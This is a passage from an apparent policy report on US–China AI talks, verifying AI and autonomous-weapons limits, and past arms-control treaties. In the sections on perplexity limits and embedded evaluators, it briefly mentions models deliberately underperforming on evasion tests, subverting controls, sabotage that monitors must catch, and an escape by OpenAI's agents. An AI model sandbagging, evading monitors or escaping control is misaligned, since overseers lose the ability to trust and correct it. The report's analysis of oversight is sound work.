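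There are good reasons to doubt that the chance is so high. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and failed to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. A country with AI far ahead of its rivals' would still face their nuclear missiles, including those on submarines. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state about to fall permanently behind would sabotage the leader's project, by cyberattack or by bombing its data centers. If so, trying to win outright could start the war it was meant to make unnecessary. But no country is known to have had AI that can do most research by itself, so the nuclear monopoly is only a rough guide.

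The race model partly supports Aschenbrenner's point about safety, since a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions. But a larger lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to take precautions, and measures that widen the lead may also increase enmity. In the two-team race, the leader's level of precautions equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If export controls on chips doubled both the American lead and enmity, the leader would be no safer.

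### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed on a few things, mostly in areas that look like a stag hunt. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by agreeing, because neither government wanted a machine to make that decision.

The Lima statement also did not rule out AI advising the people who decide. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, reasoning that a real attack would involve far more than five. A leader who ordered a launch because of a false warning from an AI system would still comply with the Lima statement, because a person made the decision.

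American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing. The two sides signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out American export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

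Trump and Xi accepted the idea at the White House that week. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House announced the dialogue as a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and said both sides would use that term, which Trump prefers, but the Chinese version quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it an AI dialogue.

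Neither side wants an accident to be mistaken for an attack. An incident channel could prevent that, but only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis.

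Bessent wanted the dialogue to go further, and said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is a sensible place to start, because sharing better tests for dangerous behavior makes both countries safer and reveals little about how to build a stronger model. But some tests, such as those that measure how well a model can hack, do reveal secrets.

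Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. Neither side has explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

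As Bessent worded it, the pledge would limit autonomous weapons very little, because a general launching a thousand of them would count as human involvement. In the same interview, he said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, which would be a far stronger rule. If the weaker version is the actual pledge, then, as the games would predict, the two powers have ruled out something neither was likely to want and left unrestricted the weapons that would give one of them an edge.

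Both governments keep competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centers abroad. Bessent said the military pledge had nothing to do with competition and that American labs had to keep their lead. But Chinese officials will probably consider the chip controls when deciding how far to trust an American promise of restraint, because the promise, unlike the controls, has not been costly so far.

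Bessent also said that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips. If so, the United States could delay for a few months with less risk than its officials usually admit. A lead depends on more than chips, and China could catch up faster by stealing models or renting computers abroad. Still, it is hard to argue both that China is far behind and that the United States has no time to be careful.

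Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make the pledge more meaningful by defining a "major" operation and listing the incidents each side must report.

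## Whether anyone can check compliance

The pledge that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen would be more useful if each government could check whether the other was keeping it. Verification includes every way of doing this, from satellite photographs to factory inspections. Negotiators can agree on what to forbid but still disagree about who may check compliance.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

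Rival states could save a lot of money by agreeing to arm less, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) attribute this to the difficulty of monitoring, which has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that the state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. An inspector who counts the missiles in a bunker also learns where the bunker is and how thick its doors are. If every inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also help an attacker, the two sides can't make a deal even if both want one.

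Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in the inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The fear can be justified. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces.

Inspections don't have to be very good to deter cheating, though. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint gives each side 3 and arming alone gives 4. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, and the rival then arms too, which leaves the cheat with 1. The cheat gets 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, on average. That is no better than the 3 from restraint once *p* reaches one third, so inspectors could miss two out of three violations and still leave cheats no better off.

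The share of cheats that inspectors must catch depends on the stakes. If undetected cheating could win a war and had a payoff of 10, inspectors would have to catch at least 78%. False alarms raise the required share because they make honesty less rewarding. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest side 10% of the time, and the accusation restarted the arms race, they would have to catch 40% of cheats instead of the third required without false alarms. Inspectors also have to catch cheating early enough for the rival to respond.

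Coe and Vaynman's problem can be added to the same game. Suppose inspections expose secrets, which lowers each side's payoff by *c*. A side that cheats loses *c* too, so the one-third threshold doesn't change, but each side now gets only 3 − *c* from the agreement. Each gets 1 from an unrestrained race, so if *c* is more than 2, both would rather race.

Inspections expose far more secrets for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe study technologies with both civilian and military uses, focusing on how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. A foreign government can count warships from a distance because they don't look like ferries. When the military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely, and when the technology is also widespread,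 a close examination exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement. AI is widespread, and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart.

### Two drones with the same parts

A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can have the same airframe, camera, computer and warhead, and may differ only in whether the program waits for an operator's command before it attacks. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that making a remotely piloted drone autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that wants to ban autonomous weapons, but considered it virtually impossible to verify that a drone's software has no autonomous mode. Armed forces would not let foreigners read the code, and could install a different version after the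 inspectors left.

A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to check, because such vehicles have no room for a crew. But around 40 countries now have armed drones (Altmann 2024, *Verification Is Possible*), and few are likely to give them up.

Gubrud and Altmann would therefore check attacks after they happen. Under their treaty, a person would have to select every target and order every attack, with narrow exceptions for defenses against incoming missiles and shells. The evidence would come from sealed records:

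1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. Physical keys identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The state keeps the record. A tamper-proof device on the console stores only the time and a "hash" of the record. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because everyone would know how it works.
3. A second glass box, on the weapon, notes when the weapon fires. It also receives the console's hash over the radio link.
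4. Inspectors visit from time to time to copy the hashes and check the boxes.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the treaty's inspectors ask the state for the record and check that it matches the hash.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work backward from the code to the file. The inspectors can therefore show that a record is unaltered without having seen its contents. This addresses Coe and Vaynman's problem because the state reveals tactical secrets only about an attack that is in dispute.

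Suppose a drone destroys a truck at 14:03:20. If the console's recorder logged a command at 14:03:12 and the weapon's recorder holds the same code, the record should show that a person chose the truck. If the weapon's recorder logged a shot with no command before it, either the drone fired by itself or the equipment failed, and the state would have to explain what happened.

Jamming is a serious problem for this scheme because many drones in Ukraine lose their radio link before they strike, so the console's code might never reach the weapon. The rules would have to allow a gap between the last command and the explosion, during which a drone could pick a different target. Cost is also a problem. Gubrud and Altmann wanted to register every remotely operated weapon and inspect its box periodically. That might work for a few hundred large drones that return to base, but Ukraine builds millions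 of small ones, most of which explode and destroy any box attached to them.

The records are also limited as evidence. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and a state could stage the video. Even a genuine record may show an officer approving whatever the software suggests. It would at least show how long the officer took and what was on the screen, information that no one outside the Israeli army has about Lavender.

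A state could also obey the rules for years while keeping an autonomous mode ready for a major war. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann call this a significant risk. They answer that effective autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is hard to hide on a large scale, though armies can now do some of it in simulation. They add routine inspections of factories and bases, along with each country's own intelligence, and conclude that no state would think cheating worth the risk. That seems right for occasional strikes in peacetime, but it is too optimistic about a state that expects to lose a war, which has little to fear from a later inquiry. They also say that weapons of strategic concern may need stronger measures.

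The leading treaty drafts don't require a person to choose each target, so checking compliance with them would need a different record. The same boxes could seal the area, time limit and target profile set at launch. An inquiry could then compare where the weapon struck with where its commander had allowed it to strike.

### Checking use instead of possession

To enforce a ban on possessing autonomous weapons, inspectors would have to establish that none of a country's armed drones had a hidden autonomous mode. A rule on use requires evidence about one attack at a time, and attacks leave wreckage, witnesses and video. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect several similar rules that have no inspections, including the ban on bullets that expand in the body.

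After the school bombing in Minab, outsiders worked out without the attacker's help which missile hit the school and how long the building had been separate from the naval base. They could not find out how the school got onto a target list, because the Pentagon kept those records secret. An attack by an autonomous drone would be harder to investigate, because its fragments would look the same as those of a piloted one. A rule on use therefore needs less inspection in peacetime, but it works only if states keep records and hand them over after an incident.

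Repeated violations are easier to catch than single ones. If each unlawful strike had an independent 1% chance of being exposed, an army that carried out 41 of them would have a better than one-in-three chance of being caught at least once. But inquiries often finish after the war ends, when the army has already gained the military benefit.

Rules on use also don't limit stockpiles. A state could lawfully own thousands of autonomous drones and release them all at the start of a war, which is what its rival would fear. Rules on use can therefore protect civilians better than they can stop an arms race. Inspectors might be able to partly check compliance with a ban on weapons that target people. They couldn't find every copy of the software, but manufacturers have to test such weapons and usually want to advertise them.

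### Following the chips

Training a frontier AI model leaves bigger physical traces than loading software onto a drone, because it takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible checks by how much cooperation they need. Governments can study satellite images without permission, but inspections need the other side's consent, and some checks would need new features in the chips.

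A full verification system would start with the chips. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips, so a register could track each one from the factory to a data center, where inspectors could compare serial numbers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from the time its signals take to reach a server. A register would miss chips sold before it began and any that a country secretly made for itself.

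Inspectors would look for undeclared data centers. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is visible from space. The research group Epoch AI already uses satellite images to estimate the size of such sites. But images can't show what the chips are computing, and several small sites are harder to spot than a large one.

Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that the chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips to learn what the chips are doing. If a secret training run occupies 10% of the chips at a site, a random sample of 44 would miss it with probability 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. If the run occupies only 1% of the chips, inspectors would need to sample 459 for the same confidence. Samples of this size are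 enough only if nobody can tamper with the fingerprints.

The inspectors would then compare the fingerprints with the developer's account of its training runs. The developer would save copies of the model at many points during training, along with the data used between them. For a few stretches chosen at random, the inspectors would start from one copy, repeat the training, and check that the result was very close to the next copy. An invented history would fail this test. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried a version on small language models. For a frontier model, the inspectors would be handling the developer's most valuable secrets, so the check might have to run in a secure facility that reported only whether the developer had passed.

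Finally, the developer's records have to cover all of its chips' time. An H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, so 100,000 of them need about 29 days to do 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. If the developer can't account for a month of those chips' time, it could have trained another model with that much computation.

| Check | What it would show | Status |
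|---|---|---|
| Sales and export records | Who bought advanced chips | In use, with gaps |
| Satellite images | Where large data centers are and roughly how big | In use |
| Location software | Roughly where a chip is | Built, but optional |
| Fingerprints from a sample of chips | Which models the chips are training | On paper |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the developer's account is true | Tested on small models |
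| International inspection of data centers | Whether the declared chips are there | On paper |

Existing checks can show where computing power is, but most methods for checking how a developer uses it are still only proposals.

Computing power is also becoming a worse guide to capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit at that level would have missed them. A lower limit would catch more models, but a run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 10,000 H100s for a month, which many more companies have.

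A rule like the waiting period in Amodei's plan is even harder to check from the outside, because the same chips running the same model could be answering customers' questions or helping to design the model's successor.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on training computation becomes less restrictive as researchers learn to train equally good models with less. OpenAI therefore wants to measure the model itself. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a measure that developers could compare and use for shared safety standards.

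A language model learns first by predicting text. At each point, it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To score the model, researchers take the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ that it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next in a test text. The loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and the perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

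Pachocki thinks that most techniques in modern AI only make use of the intelligence that comes from training models to predict, so progress in prediction is the progress to watch. He published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors see where the company stands. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

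Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. For example, developers might stop at a loss of 0.70 until their monitors could catch a set share of the sabotage attempts that testers planted.

The measure has advantages. A developer can calculate the loss before the model has learned to follow instructions, and so before anyone uses it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, called perplexity a natural metric for limits. Another METR employee thought it was much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Both comments appear in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

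But as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so developers would be guessing where to set the limit. Loss figures are also hard to compare between companies, which split text into tokens differently and train on different data. Measuring loss per character would help with the difference in tokens, but the companies would still need a test text that none of their models had seen.

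Anthropic responded on December 4, when Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" but gave three reasons not to base a limit on it alone. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them in detail.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where it gets feedback on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's figures support Kaplan on this. Mowshowitz notes that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and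 is far more capable.

Kaplan thinks developers could also game the measure by changing their training so that the loss gets worse but the finished model doesn't. This is the most damaging objection for verification, because inspectors who measured the loss correctly would still get a misleading number.

Kaplan's last concern is that limiting the first stage would push developers to do more in the second, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice settings for training models, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

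A limit could still be useful despite the first objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that open-weight models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, about half as fast as the best open models overall. The uncertainty range is wide, from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies. If it does, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, which would be a large effect for a rule about one number.

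Kaplan would track loss along with how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Each measure has its own problems. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test of evasion. But a developer would find it much harder to fake all four than to fake one. For now, the companies calculate these numbers themselves, and the public has to trust them.

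### Outsiders inside the companies

Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier developer and called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring, which an outsider with access only to the model can't see. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues that such tests could not have caught the escape of OpenAI's agents in July.

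Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions, and it began with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, with less access than METR.

Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

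Altman had promised the same level of access in September, but OpenAI's program is narrower. In November, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined project. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo's pilot is the broader of the two that the assessors have described in detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its team will look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo also won the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work. Without knowing those limits, a reader could mistake a failure to find problems for evidence that there were none. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes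 a review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk staff | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed rules | Internal alignment tests |
| Company's control over reports | Can remove preset categories | Can remove confidential information and ask for delays | The same |

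NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of Anthropic's arrangement, wrote *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* before the arrangement's terms were public. Gyges argues that METR is too small, too close to the company socially, and without any authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners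 does fail on authority, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners and they work for a regulator that can punish it.

METR can still criticize its host in public, because it publishes its own assessments. According to Anthropic, METR had already worked on several reviews of the company's risk reports in the year before it gained this access. How long a finding of low risk holds depends on the reason for it. If evaluators judged a model safe mainly because it wasn't capable enough to do serious harm, that finding wouldn't apply to a more capable replacement. A finding that the company's safeguards work would probably last longer, though evaluators would still have to repeat their tests on each new model.

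Embedded evaluators could tell Americans whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait. They would do less to convince the Chinese government, which has no reason to trust an American nonprofit, and no American developer would give Chinese inspectors company laptops. Sealed records might help here too. Developers in both countries could start depositing hashes of their training logs with a neutral body now, at little cost and without revealing what the logs contain. If the two governments later agreed on limits, inspectors could ask for particular logs and use the hashes to confirm that nobody had rewritten them since.

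## What earlier weapons bans and limits show

States have tried to ban or limit new weapons for more than a century. Some rules held through a world war, and others broke down within weeks. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compared several dozen attempts in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* to find out why.

A limit counts as a success here if states held back from what it restricted. States are more likely to want a limit if the weapon isn't very useful and seems especially horrible, because of the injuries it causes, the civilians it kills or the risk that it starts a war. Usefulness matters most. A limit is more likely to last if the line between what is allowed and what isn't is clear, if each side can see whether the others are complying, and if only a few states have to agree.

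Scharre and Lamberth found that it made almost no difference whether an agreement was legally binding. In wartime, armies held back mainly because they feared the enemy would retaliate in kind. This gives some support to the American view that non-binding rules on autonomous weapons can work, but only between states that can hurt each other.

### Bombing from the air

At a conference in The Hague in 1899, states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Delegates feared that balloons would fly over the front and bomb undefended towns. Britain did not join. When a second conference renewed the expired ban in 1907, Britain joined, but Germany, France and Russia did not. More states accepted a separate rule against bombing undefended towns by any means.

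Within weeks of the start of World War I, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. German air raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people during the war.

President Franklin Roosevelt asked for restraint again in September 1939, and Britain, France and Germany all promised not to bomb civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city had defenses and so wasn't "undefended". Poland could do little to retaliate, but Britain had a bomber force, and for almost a year Germany tried to limit its attacks there to military targets. Britain also aimed at military and industrial targets in Germany, but its bombers were so inaccurate that they often hit the surrounding cities.

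On August 24, 1940, several German bombers got lost at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, Germany began the Blitz, and neither side returned to restraint. Scharre and Lamberth blame accident, miscalculation and anger, since neither government had suddenly decided that bombing cities was in its interest.

Autonomous weapons could cause the same kind of misunderstanding. If a drone that is allowed to attack only tanks hits an apartment block, the other side can't tell whether the software made a mistake or the enemy has stopped following the rule.

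### Submarines that couldn't follow the rules

Under the traditional law of naval war, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before attacking it and bring the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaces to give a warning is easy to ram or shell, and it has no room for another ship's crew.

German submarines mostly followed the rules in the first months of World War I. Britain armed its merchant ships, supposedly only against other merchant ships, but told their captains to fire on submarines that seemed hostile. In 1915, the United States proposed that submarines approach merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused. That May, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Lusitania* without warning, killing more than 1,000 people. Germany held back for a while after American protests, then abandoned all restraint in January 1917. The United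 States entered the war that April.

Britain later proposed banning submarines, but France and others objected. The naval powers repeated the old rules in treaties of 1930 and 1936. Britain, the United States, France, Italy, Japan and Germany all accepted them before the Second World War. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered the German navy to obey them, but he began loosening the order within weeks. Britain had armed its merchant ships again, and any ship with a radio could now report a submarine's position. The U.S. Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

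The submarine rules failed because obeying them took away the submarine's main advantage, even though all the states that mattered had joined and each could see when another broke the rules. A strict rule on supervising autonomous weapons could fail for the same reason. Autonomous drones are useful partly because they can work without a radio link, so a rule that always required one would be very hard to keep in a major war. The ICRC avoids this problem by requiring supervision only as far as feasible, but that lets each army decide what is feasible.

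### Poison gas and biological weapons

The 1899 conference also banned projectiles that spread poison gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the ban covered only projectiles. Both sides were soon firing gas shells despite the ban. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, because few troops with protective gear died from it.

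The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by banning any use of gas in war, along with biological weapons. Members could still make and store gas, and many reserved the right to use it if an enemy used it first. All the major powers had gas in World War II, including the United States and Japan, which had not ratified the protocol. They hardly used it on the battlefield against anyone who could retaliate with gas. Japan used it against China, which had none. Italy, a member of the protocol, had used it against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936.

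In the same war, the same governments kept the limit on gas but abandoned the limit on bombing cities. Gas could still have been useful, since few civilians had good protection against it. Scharre and Lamberth think the rule's simplicity helped. They cite the strategist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that "no gas" is unambiguous while "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and when. Leaders could also keep gas in depots under central control, whereas bomber crews had to find their targets every night. Autonomous drones spread among thousands of small units would be more like the bombers in this respect.

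The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further by banning production and stockpiles and setting up inspections. It has 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile in 2023. Syria used gas before and after joining, often against civilians who had no protection and no way to retaliate.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Nearly every state has joined, but the treaty has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it while building a large secret weapons program that lasted into the 1990s. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the real cause until 1992.

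Scharre and Lamberth still class this ban as generally successful. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* similarly argues that such bans matter even when states violate them, because scientists can't work on the weapons openly. Calling the ban a success is fair if the aim is to prevent the use of biological weapons, since the Soviet Union is not known to have used its arsenal in war. But a government that fears what its rival might do in the next war would call the ban a failure. Any ban on possessing autonomous weapons would have the same weakness, because targeting software is even easier to hide than a germ laboratory.

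### Blinding lasers

In the early 1990s, armies were getting close to fielding lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. The CCW's parties banned them in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. The United States, Russia and China have joined the ban, and no army is known to have deployed one of these lasers since.

Treaty supporters like the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent because it came early and the major powers accepted it. But states gave up very little, since armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, which achieves much the same thing on the battlefield.

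The wording has also lasted well. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so it depends on the weapon's purpose rather than technical details that go out of date. Negotiators could similarly ban autonomous weapons designed to target people. They would find it harder to offer armies a good substitute. A piloted drone can usually do the same job, but it needs a pilot with a working link to it. Russia and Ukraine already control some drones through fiber-optic cables, which jammers can't affect, though the cables limit range and can snag or break.

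### Landmines and cluster munitions

A 1980 CCW protocol allowed armies to use landmines if they followed rules meant to keep the mines away from civilians. Many ignored the rules, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. When the CCW's parties met to discuss this in 1995, only 14 states supported a ban. The stricter protocol they adopted the next year still allowed anti-personnel mines.

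In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In what became known as the Ottawa process, Canada worked with campaign groups and a coalition of small and middle powers, and deliberately avoided the consensus rule, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Members promise never "under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mines from their land within ten.

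The treaty has achieved a lot without the states that haven't joined. Global Rift reports that members have destroyed more than 55 million mines and that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The treaty's effect on non-members has been less stable. The United States pledged in 2014 not to use these mines outside the Korean Peninsula, dropped the pledge in 2020, restored it in 2022, and sent mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty, in 2024.

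Cluster munitions are bombs or shells that scatter smaller bomblets over an area. Bomblets that fail to explode can kill people years later. In the 1999 Kosovo war, American and British aircraft dropped about 380,000 bomblets. If 5% failed, about 19,000 live bomblets remained on the ground.

After states in the CCW failed to agree on a ban in 2006, Norway led separate negotiations, the Oslo process, and 94 states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China again did not join. Scharre and Lamberth found in 2022 that no member had used cluster munitions since joining, but non-members such as Russia, Syria and Saudi Arabia had.

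Negotiators put the exceptions to both treaties in the definitions, so the treaties look like total bans. The mine treaty allows anti-vehicle mines. The cluster treaty allows munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, detects and attacks a single target, and can destroy or deactivate itself. Australia insisted on terms that let it keep an artillery shell that releases two tank-seeking bomblets. A humanitarian treaty therefore already allows a weapon that selects its own targets, and includes this ability among its safeguards, at least when the targets are vehicles.

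### The states that left

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty on December 27, 2025, according to the demining charity MAG. Finland followed on January 10, 2026, and Poland on February 20. No state had withdrawn before, as Ichikawa noted in *Statement by the 22MSP President* (2025). Lithuania had also become the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty, in March 2025.

In *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, Liang (2025) reports that the Baltic and Polish defense ministers cited growing threats to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus. Zaghloul (2026) reports in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* that Finland plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028.

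These exits fit the conditions for success well. Mines are more useful to a country that fears an invasion by land, and Russia had never joined the treaty, so its neighbors got no promise of Russian restraint in return for staying. But a threatening neighbor doesn't always lead a country to leave. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in, although its border is much shorter than Finland's.

Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty until the end of its war with Russia, which the treaty doesn't allow. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) explains that a member may withdraw with six months' notice, but the withdrawal doesn't take effect if the member is at war. The rule is meant to stop states from abandoning the ban when they are most tempted to lay mines, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave before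 one starts. Negotiators of a treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same dilemma when writing its withdrawal rules.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and attributes the increase partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The five withdrawals can't explain it, because all five states were still members for almost the whole year. The Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that half of the casualties were in Myanmar, where both sides in a civil war lay mines, and Syria, where people are returning to mined land after the war.

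The treaty still has 162 members, and the five that left withdrew legally instead of secretly violating it. But most of the remaining members don't expect an invasion, so their staying is weaker evidence that the norm is strong than the departures are that it has limits. Russia's neighbors also have good reason to want autonomous drones. They would be more likely to stay in a treaty that let them keep autonomous missile defenses and anti-tank weapons than in one that banned those too.

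### Comparing the cases

The ratings below are rough, and the evidence for them comes mostly from Scharre and Lamberth.

| Limit | Military value | Perceived horror | Clear line? | Can others check? | States needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
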